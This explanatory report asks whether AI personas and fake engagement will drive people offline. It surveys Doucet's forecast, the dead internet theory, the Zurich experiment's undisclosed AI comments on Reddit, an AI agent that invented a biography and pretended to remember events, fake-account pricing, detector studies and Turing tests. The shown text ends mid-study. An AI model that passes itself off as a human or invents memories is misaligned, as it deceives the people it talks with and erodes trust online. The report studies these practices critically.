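# Will AI personas and fake engagement push people from online to face-to-face contact?

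## The forecast and what it assumes

Since late 2022, some writers have forecast that artificial intelligence will push people off the internet and back to meeting in person. They expect social networks, dating apps and comment sections to fill with accounts that seem human but whose text is written by AI. They predict that users will no longer be able to tell a sincere stranger from a machine or someone putting on an act and will stop trusting what they see, and that some will then spend less time online and more time with people face to face.

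The forecast combines two claims, that people will value face-to-face contact more and that they will have more of it. Someone can want an evening with friends and still spend it on their phone, so evidence for the first claim is only weak evidence for the second.

### Personas, agents, engagement and performance

An AI persona is an account or character with its own name, history and manner, whose words an AI system produces. The term applies whether the operators admit this or hide it. Some personas already have large audiences. LADbible published *People are concerned the 'dead internet theory' is finally coming true* (2026) in response to many AI-made characters with tens of thousands of followers.

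An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself over many steps. It can post, answer replies and send private messages without a person approving each action. One agent can run a persona, and a group can run many. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Sander van der Linden, Dawn Song, Jonas Kunst and colleagues describe groups of agents that could coordinate in secret, infiltrate communities and evade existing detectors. They call this development imminent.

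Fake engagement means likes, follows, comments or views that come from automation or a paid supplier and are presented as the reactions of interested people. It imitates an audience, whereas a persona imitates a person, and it doesn't require AI. Because it is an ordinary commercial product, NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, could test in 2025 how well platforms detect and remove it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026) reports the results.

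"Performative" describes things people say or do mainly to make an impression on an audience. The idea comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, whose *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956) described everyday life as theatre. People play a part on the front stage, where others are watching, and drop it back stage, as a waiter does when he goes from the dining room into the kitchen.

Goffman wrote about face-to-face life, so on his account meeting in person is a performance too. The advantage of meeting is that performers have less control. Their expressions can give them away, and people who know them from elsewhere can turn up. Online, a person's polished post and an AI persona's post can look much the same, and readers rarely see the back stage of either.

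### Doucet's Great Logging Off

The most detailed version of the forecast is Lars Doucet's essay *AI: Markets for Lemons, and the Great Logging Off*, from the end of 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Doucet came from video game development and worked for a company that values property for local tax offices. He disclosed that the company's lead investor was a fund led by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

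Doucet starts from the choice between quantity and quality that anyone running a deceptive operation faced before chatbots. A program could send one message a million times, but readers soon learned to spot the message, and a convincing con needed a person to type it. Chatbots remove that choice because they can write a million different messages and answer the replies.

Doucet imagines one operator with a thousand accounts. Each posts about knitting or trout fishing for months and shows a mild side interest in geopolitics, until the operator needs a thousand voices to agree on something. In his dating-app example, men meet fictional women who string them along and then ask for money. Real women then find the men they meet dismissive and hostile, because those men have learned to treat any interest as a scam. This last step matters most for the forecast because the fakes have begun to damage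 dealings between real people. Doucet explains the damage with the economists' "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good from bad pay less for everything and good sellers leave. When most of the "people" someone meets online are fake, he writes, "I think people start logging off."

He then makes seven predictions:

1. The big open social networks decline, and fragmented, smaller spaces replace them.
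2. People put a premium on accounts that are verifiably human. They find them either in invitation-only groups or on large platforms that do the vetting, and he expects those platforms to demand passports and driving licences, with eager help from governments.
3. Private socialising becomes more prized. Group chats gain, and so do games that small groups of friends can play together.
4. An openly "offline" culture returns, to the point of fetish. Doucet saw early signs in the well-off families and technology workers who limit their children's screen time.
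5. Some people sink much deeper into the online world, as AI makes new kinds of addictive entertainment possible.
6. Civilisation adapts. Cultures that prize family, community and regular face-to-face contact, and that help young people find spouses, do better than cultures that do not.
7. Real estate prices keep rising. People who log off will pay more to live in dense, sociable places, and, by David Ricardo's law of rent, gains in productivity tend to end up in the price of land anyway.

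Only the predictions about offline culture and the success of sociable cultures, and half of the argument about house prices, are mainly about life away from the screen, so "logging off" is an odd label for the list. The predictions about small networks, verified accounts and private groups describe people who are still online, but in places that are harder to get into. The fifth prediction describes the opposite of a retreat from online life.

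Doucet wrote that he had no idea whether the Great Logging Off would become the majority position, because of the pull of addictive entertainment, which he compared to refined sugar. He expected the population to split, with some people logging off and others becoming more immersed online.

He also listed what the predictions depend on. First, ChatGPT-style systems have to scale and get cheaper. He had heard that each chat cost a few cents, and he noted that even one cent per email would make a spammer hesitate to send a million. Second, people have to need contact with other people, deep down, to stay happy and sane in the long run. Third, AI has to remain an imperfect substitute for that contact. The fourth item is anything he had failed to consider.

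The assumption about cost concerns only the supply of fakes. The other two are about what people want, so counting bots can't settle them. If an AI companion is good enough for a lonely person, the spread of fakes that drives other users away may keep that person online.

The forecast also assumes that people will spend the hours they take back from the internet with other people. They could as easily spend them on television, work or sleep. Meeting depends on others being willing to meet, so a person who logs off while their friends stay in the group chat may end up with less company than before.

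### How the predictions stand

Doucet put his seven predictions on Manifold, a website where people bet, mostly with play money, on how questions will turn out. In the main market, *How many of my predictions in "Markets for Lemons..."*, people bet on how many will have come true by the end of 2027. The market stays open until then. In June 2025, the expected answer was 4.5.

That number deserves little weight, because only 22 people had traded and Doucet will decide the result "in my sole opinion". More importantly, a high score would not show that people had moved offline. Five of the seven predictions would come true if open networks shrank, identity checks spread, private groups grew, some users got hooked on AI entertainment and house prices rose, and none of these requires people to meet in person more often. One trader also objected that anything that depends on natural selection would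 happen far too slowly to show up. Doucet partly agreed, and said that cultural change would probably far outweigh biological change.

The house price prediction has its own market, Doucet's *Will Real Estate Prices in the US increase by at least 25%*. It resolves "yes" if the average American sale price reaches $678,625 before 2028, up from $542,900 in the third quarter of 2022. In December 2025, with 38 traders, the chance was 26%. The market requires a 25% rise, while the essay predicted only that prices would continue to rise. The traders who explained their bets wrote about interest rates, inflation and the Federal Reserve. House prices move for so many reasons that neither result would be much evidence of whether people want to live near their friends.

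A third market comes closest to Doucet's thousand-account scenario. Its traders bet on whether highly sophisticated swarms of AI-run fake accounts, with aged post histories, would appear before the end of 2025. According to *Manifold Creator*, a list of Doucet's markets, it closed at an 85% chance of "yes" after 72 people had traded, and in June 2026 it still had no official result. None of the three markets covers how often people will meet in person.

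### Other routes to the same forecast

The blogger who writes as Philosophy Bear reached a similar conclusion from left-wing politics. Bear argues that armies of bots need expensive hardware, so the wealthy will control the largest ones, which will erode whatever democracy the internet has. Charging users a fee to keep bots out would also make it less democratic. Bear's advice, which Scott Alexander quotes on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is to "log off and start forming connections and organizations in real life now."

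Alexander describes a milder and a worse version of the fear behind the advice. In the milder one, friendly chatbots reply to people and message them privately, arguing patiently for a cause. In the worse one, half of a person's online friends of many months are secretly propaganda bots, so checking what one's friends think becomes unreliable. Alexander doubts that it will go that far, because he expects filters against bots to keep pace. Bear is recommending that people organise in person, which is not evidence that they will.

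The writer Jhave proposed a stranger version of the forecast in *'Dead World' Theory*, published on 31 January 2026 in response to Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and reply to one another. He suggests that bots standing in for people online might end human-to-human communication, or might strengthen the need for authentic contact, so that people increasingly seek out live events and encounters. He writes that perhaps both will happen.

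Unlike Doucet, Jhave does not treat the physical world as a refuge. He expects agents to take over the work of cashiers, cab drivers, waiters, teachers and therapists, leaving fewer occasions for face-to-face contact. He also says people in bars, parks and living rooms already sit looking at their feeds. If he is right, people could crave face-to-face contact more while having less of it, so the desire for contact and the amount of contact need separate evidence. Jhave gives evidence of what AI systems could do by January 2026, but he guesses at how people would react.

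Many people first meet these ideas through the dead internet theory, which spread from a 2021 post on a small forum, Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe. According to the post, the internet was once full of human life but is now run by bots, for bots. The full version is a conspiracy theory in which powerful institutions did this on purpose. *The ‘Dead-Internet Theory’ Is Wrong but Feels True* (Tiffany, 2021), published in *The Atlantic*, was an early mainstream account. It opens with near-identical tweets from accounts with girlish names, including "i hate texting i just want to hold ur hand", which each got between 16,000 and 48,000 likes. These accounts were repeating, for likes, a wish to put the phone down and be with someone.

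People who use the phrase "dead internet" now mostly leave out the conspiracy. Sam Altman wrote on X that he had never taken the theory that seriously, but that there seemed to be a lot of accounts run by language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Mykonos Ticker's *What to Know About the "Dead Internet" Theory* reports that people mocked him for this because his company sells ChatGPT. Rogelberg (2025), in *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says 'so much of the internet is dead'*, reports that Ohanian blames bots and "quasi-AI, LinkedIn slop". A 2026 article in the magazine *Computer*, summarised in Wikipedia's *Dead Internet theory*, separates a "leaner" version of the theory, built on the core evidence, from the "conspiracy-laden" one.

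Even the lean version varies in strength. Tec de Monterrey's *The dead internet theory* collects three academic wordings. In one, from 2025, AI-generated content fills the internet and human activity recedes into the background. In another from the same year, non-human activity and corporate agendas dominate social media and hinder authentic interaction. In the third, from 2026, humans no longer power the internet. Someone could accept the first and still find plenty of real people to talk to online, which is hard to reconcile with the third.

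The worry has also moved from who controls the internet to whether the people on it are real. Aaron Schultz (2025), a philosopher at Michigan State University, calls the thought that a machine made everything he reads, watches and hears "alienating", and connects it to the philosophical problem of how we know that other minds exist. In *What is the 'Dead Internet Theory' and should humanity be worried?*, published on the technology site Engadget in November, Paul (2026) asked whether people will still be able to connect meaningfully online as AI-generated content takes over. The dead internet theory describes only what is on the internet, so even proving it would not show what people will do next.

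### Five links and three rivals

Put together, these writers describe a chain of causes with five links:

1. **Many fakes.** AI personas and fake engagement become common in the places where people spend time online.
2. **People cannot tell.** Users fail to distinguish them from real people and real reactions.
3. **Trust falls.** Users come to doubt strangers online in general, including the real ones.
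4. **Use falls.** Because of that doubt, they spend less time on the platforms.
5. **People meet in person.** Some of the time and attention they withdraw goes to face-to-face contact.

Each step in the forecast can fail separately. Fakes can be numerous but appear mostly where few people go. Users can distrust a platform but keep using it, as many people do with news they think is biased. They can also leave the platform without meeting people in person more often.

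A chain of predictions is also less likely to hold than it seems to a reader. If, for illustration, each link has an 80% chance of holding when the ones before it have held, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. At 60% a link, it is about 8%. Doucet makes a related point about his own essay, saying that a series of specific predictions is easy to make compelling and that his "just happens to fit together logically".

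The second and third links are in some tension. If nobody suspected the fakes, people would have no reason to lose trust and would go on chatting with machines. The forecast requires users who cannot identify individual fake accounts but believe that fakes are everywhere. News coverage, bad experiences or an occasional exposed bot could create that belief. People might also greatly overestimate how common fakes are, in which case trust would fall even where fakes are rare.

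Three outcomes other than a retreat offline are possible. In the first, people complain, adapt and keep scrolling, so the chain breaks at the fourth link or earlier. In the second, people leave the open platforms but stay online. They move to private groups, such as group chats, that are open only to invited or known people, or to platforms with identity verification, which checks that an account belongs to a real, or a particular, person. Doucet's second and third predictions describe this outcome. In the third, people replace some human contact with AI-made feeds or with AI companions, systems that they knowingly use as a friend, partner or confidant. The suspicion that drives the chain has little effect on the use of companions, because nobody is deceiving the user about what the companion is.

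These outcomes can occur together. In a single week, one person could use a family group chat, talk to an AI companion every night and join a running club. Joining the club would not by itself confirm the forecast, because people take up face-to-face activities for many reasons, such as health, loneliness or a move to a new city. A rise in face-to-face contact supports the forecast only if distrust of what is online helped cause it.

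## How AI personas and fake engagement work, and how common they are

The forecast depends first on the supply of fakes. "Fake" can mean anything from a manager using a chatbot to polish a paragraph to a thousand accounts with no real people behind them.

### Posts that AI alters or writes

The smallest step is an AI-altered post, which a person drafts and an AI system rewrites. The post still carries a real person's name and usually that person's own opinion. LinkedIn, the professional network, added a button for this to its posting box, labelled "Write with AI" and later renamed "Enhance post", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company said it would replace the tool with a proofreader that leaves the user's voice alone.

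A person needs only an account and a short instruction to generate an entire post with AI, and may contribute nothing beyond the topic. This is cheap enough to suit people who want to publish in volume. PPC Land describes a network of more than 200 websites, exposed in March 2026, that used language models to produce clickbait for as little as $2.25 an article.

### Clones that answer for a real person

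An AI clone goes further, because it deals with other people while its owner is away. *Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025) defines a clone as something an AI system builds from a particular person's data, which responds to new messages as that person would and acts through the platform's ordinary functions, such as posts and direct messages. The paper describes eight possible uses, including keeping the owner active by liking and answering friends' posts, introducing the owner to new contacts, and turning down invitations.

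The researchers showed these designs to 14 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn and to 18 of their friends. They also used GPT-4 and samples of each person's conversations to build working chatbots of six of the users, and let the friends chat with them. Participants thought clones could be convenient and comforting but could also threaten authenticity. Some expected to behave more like their clones so that nobody would notice a mismatch. Most of the designs existed only on paper, so the study is better evidence of what worries people than of what they would do with a real clone.

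Real people's voices are easy to clone. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), the journalist Evan Ratliff says he recently cloned someone's voice from a minute or two of audio and connected it to a phone line in about 15 minutes. His own clone passed his bank's voice check but was less good at imitating him in other ways. His wife laughed as soon as she heard the first version, and when he had two copies phone each other, each named the same children and neither remarked on it. The clone now mostly answers calls from scammers, who often open with an AI voice too.

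### Kyle Law, the AI cofounder

An invented persona needs a history that stays the same from one conversation to the next, even though it isn't copied from a real person. Ratliff created such personas for his next project, HurumoAI, a company he started in June 2025 in which every other founder and employee was an AI agent. The chief executive was an agent named Kyle Law. Ratliff told the story in his podcast *Shell Game*.

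Ratliff gave the agent little more than a role, that of a start-up type thinking about founding a company. When he phoned and asked about its past, it said it had gone to Stanford and worked at two earlier start-ups, one of them in financial technology. None of that was in its instructions. The answer went into a Google document called "Kyle's memory", which the agent consulted in later conversations, so it repeated the story and the document grew. Ratliff thinks it reached about 300 pages. If a stranger wrote to the agent pretending to recall a trip together, it replied as though it remembered, and the trip went into the document too.

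The agents acted only when something triggered them, such as a calendar alert or an incoming email. But one agent's message triggered another's reply, so unless their instructions set a limit, they kept chatting about weekend hikes until the account ran out of credit. One operator could fill a comment thread in the same way.

In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff says he told each agent to make itself a LinkedIn profile, and each one logged in and filled out the form. LinkedIn soon banned all the profiles except Kyle's, and Ratliff doesn't know why that one survived. Kyle posted about start-up life in the style of a LinkedIn influencer, with a pithy opening, a couple of paragraphs and a question for readers. The account gained more than 300 connections. Ratliff thinks most of those people, but not all, knew that Kyle was an AI.

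After hearing the podcast, LinkedIn's marketing department invited Ratliff to talk about AI agents and asked whether Kyle could speak too. The two spoke by video to LinkedIn employees, and Ratliff believes more than 500 attended. LinkedIn banned Kyle the next day.

The case shows how little an operator needs to supply. It is weaker evidence that personas can go undetected, because LinkedIn removed the other agents quickly and the people who invited Kyle already knew it was an AI agent. The timing suggests that the talk drew attention to the account, though Ratliff doesn't say what prompted the ban. By his account, LinkedIn objected to "inauthentic engagement", and he replied that half the people on the platform already write their posts with AI. That was a guess, but the measurements of LinkedIn give a similar figure.

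### The undisclosed comments on r/changemyview

Kyle's connections could have found out that Kyle was an AI, but the people in the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, a site of user-run forums, had no way to know they were reading AI comments. The experiment took place on r/changemyview, a forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and hear arguments against it. Anyone whose mind changes awards the commenter a "delta". The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments.

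*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, by the forum's volunteer moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), is the main account. Over several months, the researchers used multiple accounts to post AI-written replies. One language model inferred a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, and the models that wrote the replies received this profile along with the post. Researchers reviewed each comment for harm before it was posted but wrote none themselves. The invented speakers included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

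Ho (2025) reports that the researchers began with 34 accounts and posted about 1,700 comments. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the accounts, hiding their posts from other users. The other 13 match the list of active accounts that the researchers gave the moderators. Reddit's chief legal officer said the company did not know about the experiment until it was over, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit had apparently shadow-banned most of the accounts without noticing that they were connected.

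Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit* reports that, in a draft of the results, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured in deltas. That is a large effect, and the users didn't know they were arguing with a machine. But they had come to the forum to hear the other side, and a delta records what a user says at the time about whether their view has changed. The moderators also objected that the researchers had used several different models, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

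The ethics commission had approved arguments that appealed to people's values, but the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The university formally warned the principal investigator but declined to oppose publication, saying the project gave important insights at minimal risk. It also stood by its approval of the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

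The experiment comes close to what Doucet imagined, since a small team ran dozens of believable personas for months in a place where people go to talk sincerely. But it took more work than Doucet's version, because a human read every comment.

### Bought accounts, likes and comments

Simple fake engagement needs only accounts, not an invented character. Most platforms try to check that a new user is a person by texting a code to a phone number. Underground sellers use banks of thousands of SIM cards to supply these codes in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the codes' daily prices in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

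Verifying fake accounts is cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives worldwide average prices of 8 cents per account on Meta's services, 10 cents on X and Instagram, and 11 cents on TikTok and LinkedIn. WhatsApp and Telegram cost more, at $1.02 and 89 cents. Prices vary even more by country. In the year to July 2025, the average was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID, compared with 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain.

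At 11 cents each, verifying Doucet's thousand accounts on LinkedIn would cost $110. When the researchers tried to verify fake American accounts on Facebook, one big seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Even if only one attempt in five succeeded and the buyer paid for every failure, verifying the thousand accounts would cost about $550. The accounts would still be empty, and filling them with months of posts about knitting and trout fishing would cost extra.

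Fake reactions are also for sale. A 2022 study by one of the same researchers found that ten euros bought an average of about 90,000 views or 200 comments on a post, so a comment cost about 450 times as much as a view. ChatGPT appeared that same year, and comments are the kind of fake engagement that language models can most obviously make cheaper.

Prices for fake accounts also give some indication of demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The researchers found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. They argue that operators need local numbers on Telegram and WhatsApp because those platforms show the account's phone number, while a Facebook account registered anywhere can post about any country's election.

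### Why recommendation systems reward them

Most people see these posts because a recommendation system picks them. The system estimates which posts each user will click, react to, comment on or look at for longer, partly from how other people have responded, and shows those first. It can do this without information about whether a person wrote the post or meant it. Someone who can produce a hundred posts with the effort of one therefore gets a hundred chances to have one spread widely, and bought likes can raise the system's estimates.

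In an early example from 2024, spam pages filled Facebook with AI-made images, and in many cases Facebook's own algorithm appeared to be boosting them, according to Michigan Public (2024). Josh Goldstein, a research fellow at Georgetown University, said the images "were really getting a ton of traction".

Platforms can change what their systems reward, and by 2026 they were making different choices from one another. LinkedIn said it would show generic AI posts to fewer people, added a button for reporting "AI slop" and stepped up its detection of bots. Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed. In the same week, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's new image and video generators would "dramatically expand the universe of content" on its platforms. A company that earns money from time spent in a feed has little reason to remove AI material that people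 enjoy, so the supply of that material depends on business decisions as well as cost.

### How much of what people read is AI-written

The best measurement of what people see comes from Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector. In April 2026 it released a Chrome extension that checks posts as the user scrolls past them. By July, users who agreed to share their results had provided data on 1,002,627 posts from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit. Pangram counted each post once and left out those under 50 words, because its detector is unreliable on very short texts. The percentages below are the shares that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated, as reproduced in The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*.

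| Platform | 50 to 250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

LinkedIn accounted for about a third of the posts scanned and 62% of those Pangram flagged as AI-generated. On Reddit, 11.6% of the posts that start a discussion were AI-generated, while 98.1% of replies were human. Replies made up 72% of what users scanned there, so Reddit's overall rate is much lower than the rate for opening posts. Pangram suggests that Reddit's spam rules catch accounts that post many replies but let through the smaller number of posts that set the topic of discussion.

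Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, calls the results a "lower bound". He told 404 Media, in *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, that people who install an AI detector probably care more than most about avoiding AI text and are more likely to mute those who post it. That is plausible, but people may also install a detector because their feeds are already full of AI text, which would inflate the figure. Pangram puts its false alarm rate at one in 10,000. If that holds for posts like these, about a hundred of the million are false alarms.

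Originality.ai, which also sells a detector, found about twice as much AI writing on LinkedIn. In July 2026 the firm ran 90 searches across nine topics, removed duplicates and posts under 100 words, and checked 5,000 public posts (Gillham, *LinkedIn AI Content Study*, 2026). It classed 4,061, or 81.2%, as "Likely AI".

The 41% and 81% figures don't contradict each other, because the firms measured different things. One difference is where the posts came from. Pangram sampled posts that its users came across, which are more likely to be popular ones because those reach more people. Originality.ai took whatever its searches returned, including posts that may have had hardly any readers. If people who post in bulk rely on AI and get little attention, a search will return a much higher share of AI writing than a feed will.

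The firms also used different definitions of an AI-generated post. Pangram's 41% covers only posts it judged fully AI-generated, and it puts mixed posts in a separate class. Originality.ai applies a "15% AI Allowance", which suggests that a post can count as "Likely AI" even when a person wrote a good part of it. On X, Pangram classed 23.9% of long articles as fully AI-generated and another 22.9% as mixed, so counting both nearly doubles the figure.

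Post length, however, makes the gap harder to explain. Originality.ai included posts as short as 100 words, many of which would fall in Pangram's shorter band, where the LinkedIn rate is 30%. Based on length alone, Originality.ai should have found less AI writing than Pangram's 41%. Sampling and threshold, and perhaps errors by either detector, must account for all of the difference. No one has publicly tested both detectors on the same posts, so how much each factor contributes is unknown.

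Originality.ai's earlier figure of 53.7%, published in January 2026, is not a reliable baseline for a trend either. Its sample came from 99 influential profiles, according to PPC Land, and influential people may write differently from people found through a search.

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from a web archive for July 2026 and found substantial signs of AI writing in 10% of them, up from roughly 2% five years before, according to Fortune (2026). Pew doesn't sell an AI detector, although it used Open Pangram, a tool from a company that does. Many of the sampled pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages published since its release, the share was over a third, much closer to the figures for long posts on social media.

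### Blocked comments and bot traffic

Platforms know more about automated accounts than outsiders do, but they publish little. On 30 July 2026 LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, wrote that the company was blocking hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day and had prevented billions of other attempts at automation, such as posting at scale, in the previous couple of months. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article combines the two as "billions of automated comment attempts", but at a few hundred thousand a day, blocked comments would total tens of millions over two months.

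Both numbers count blocked attempts. One program that retries all day can produce thousands of them, and LinkedIn did not say how many automated comments got through. The figures show that many people are trying, which fits with an account costing 11 cents, but they can't be used to estimate how many comments under a post are fake.

The statistic that people most often quote to show that bots have taken over is the share of web page requests that come from bots, tracked by Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. IBM's *The web’s top user?* reports that the share was 57.6% in June 2026, and Fortune gave 61.9% in late August. A request is a computer asking for a page, so these figures don't measure how many posts come from bots.

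Much of this traffic comes from search engines, companies collecting text and AI agents looking things up. Sandi Besen, a research engineer at IBM, points out that a single question to a research agent can set off some 20 searches, so one person asking a chatbot about shoes can show up as many bot visits. The bot share also depends on which traffic is counted. In September 2025, Cloudflare put bots at only about 30% of all web traffic, according to FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025).

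The count also leaves out mobile apps, as VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* notes, and much social media use happens in apps. On a website, a successful fake account can raise the human share of requests. If a program publishes one post and 10,000 people open the page to read it, the count gains a handful of bot requests and 10,000 human ones.

### AI-written posts under real names

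The Pangram and Originality.ai figures have a similar limit, since they measure whether AI wrote the text but not whether a real person owns the account. LinkedIn, where people usually appear under their own names and next to their employers, has the most AI writing of the five platforms. After Stanford researchers found profiles with AI-made faces, a spokesperson told Michigan Public (2022) that LinkedIn has long required every profile to represent a real person. Pangram concluded that people are more willing to let AI speak for them in professional settings tied to their real identity than on casual or anonymous platforms.

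Real people also publish text that detectors class as AI-generated or that AI has heavily edited. When a LinkedIn executive announced that the company would show AI posts to fewer people, Pangram's detector classed the announcement as AI-generated. Originality.ai's report on AI writing ends with a note that it involved "significant AI editing".

A high rate of AI writing is therefore poor evidence that a platform is full of fake people, and these figures don't show that LinkedIn is mostly bots. AI writing may still matter to the forecast, because a reader can find a real colleague's AI-written post as empty as a stranger's, and Goffman would regard both as performances.

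Pangram's data can also understate fake engagement. A fake account can like, follow and leave ten-word comments without appearing in the data, which excludes text under 50 words. Longer comments can be too few to affect the totals. The Zurich accounts wrote replies, the category Pangram found to be 98% human on Reddit a year later, and 1,700 comments would not visibly change the percentage on a site that large. A low rate of AI text therefore can't rule out an operation that small, even one that changes many people's minds.

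## Whether people can tell AI from humans, and what suspicion does to trust

Researchers have mostly studied detection and suspicion separately. To test detection, they ask people to guess whether a person or a machine wrote something. To test suspicion, they tell people that AI may have written a text, then ask how much they trust the author.

### Guessing who wrote a profile

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) collected people's short self-introductions from professional, dating and home-rental sites, and trained language models from before ChatGPT to write similar ones. Over six experiments, 4,600 people read 7,600 of these profiles between them and guessed whether a person or an AI system had written each one.

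In the three main experiments, people guessed right 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Paying them for correct answers did not help, and neither did immediate feedback. No demographic group did better than the others.

People still agreed with one another slightly more often than chance about which profiles looked like AI, so they must have shared some wrong ideas about how AI writes. Jakesch and his co-authors compared the features that made readers suspect AI with those that AI profiles actually had. Readers were right to suspect nonsensical or repetitive text, but they also suspected profiles with grammatical mistakes, long words or unusual word pairs, and people had written most of those profiles. They took mentions of family and the word "I" as signs of a human writer, although AI profiles contained these just as often.

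Someone who looked only for nonsense and repetition would have been right 58.8% of the time. That is still a poor rate, and better models make these mistakes less often.

An operator can also exploit the wrong cues people use to tell AI from humans. In three further experiments, the researchers trained software to predict which profiles people would take for human, and used it to choose the most convincing AI-written ones. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by people.

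### Questioning the suspect

Unlike a profile, an account in a chat can answer questions. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and then decides which is the person.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge talk to a human and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then choose which was human. Judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona and 36% of the time when it wasn't. A figure above 50% means that judges picked the model more often than the real human. Another model, LLaMa-3.1, reached 56% with a persona, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. The difference a persona makes matters for the forecast because anyone running fake accounts would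 routinely give them personas.

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) followed Turing's original instructions more closely than the five-minute tests did and set no time limit. Only one of their participants mistook the language model, a GPT-4 model, for a person. The extra time may have helped the judges, or the model may have been easier to identify as AI.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a Finnish test from May 2026 that used a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, and had no time limit. The researchers expected the model to struggle because models are trained on far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They gave the model the same description of the game that the human players read and had it write its own instructions, rather than writing a persona for it.

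Thirty-six people each judged one game, which took between 30 and 100 minutes. Seventeen were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance, but that standard was generous. It required only that the judges not do significantly better than chance, and 36 games are too few to rule out judges who would be right 60% of the time. Still, 16 judges were wrong, whereas Temtsin and colleagues found only one mistake.

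Judges typically asked about five questions and recorded a guess and a reason after each answer, which let Segersven and Henttonen see which approaches worked. Half the judges began by looking at the language. Guesses based on it were worse than chance, with wrong ones outnumbering right ones by 35 percentage points. In the researchers' example, a judge cited a missing comma and an informal word like "gonna" as signs of a human, but ChatGPT could produce both. Judges did somewhat better when they asked about memories, feelings and tastes, and perhaps better still when they probed the known weaknesses of language models, though that last result fell just short of statistical significance. The categories are rough, since the two researchers at first disagreed about how to sort 39% of the exchanges.

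Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers. The model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Doucet's imaginary trout-fishing accounts might fail the same way if an experienced angler questioned them closely, but most people in an online group don't question one another that closely.

Speech is easier to judge than text, at least for now. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test on recorded dialogues, listeners were right about 73% of the time and recognised 84% of the conversations between a human and a machine. Nine AI models averaged only 45% on the same task. A phone call may therefore expose a fake that a text chat would not, although a cloned voice did get past Ratliff's bank.

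People may also be better at detecting AI when they work together. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where users work out as a group whether something is AI-made. It also reviews earlier experiments, in which individuals' accuracy often fell towards chance as AI output improved, though training helped people recognise AI-made faces. The forum differs from an ordinary feed because its users enjoy the puzzle and are prompted to consider whether something is AI-made.

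### Can readers spot AI-polished LinkedIn posts?

Those tests compare human writing with text that a machine wrote from scratch. AI-altered posts, which start from a person's own draft, are a subtler case. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, November 2026) is the most direct test of them.

They began with a collection of real ChatGPT conversations and looked for people asking for help with an existing social media post. Only 53 conversations in more than half a million qualified, and LinkedIn was the most common destination. From these the researchers developed four instructions:

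1. Refine the post.
2. Refine it to fit LinkedIn, but make it not sound like AI.
3. Refine it to fit LinkedIn.
4. Refine it to fit LinkedIn and add one idea that it did not contain.

They took six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020, so that no chatbot could have helped write them, and applied each instruction to them with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma3:4b. This produced 48 altered posts to compare with the six originals.

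Each participant used LinkedIn at least once a month and saw four posts, one original and three altered, but never two versions of the same post. Without any mention of AI, participants rated on a five-point scale whether the author knew the topic, had thought about readers and seemed honest, and whether the post was trustworthy. These questions mix trust in the author with trust in the post. Participants then saw the posts again and said whether a human had written each one without AI. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The results cover 214 people, including 20 from a pilot.

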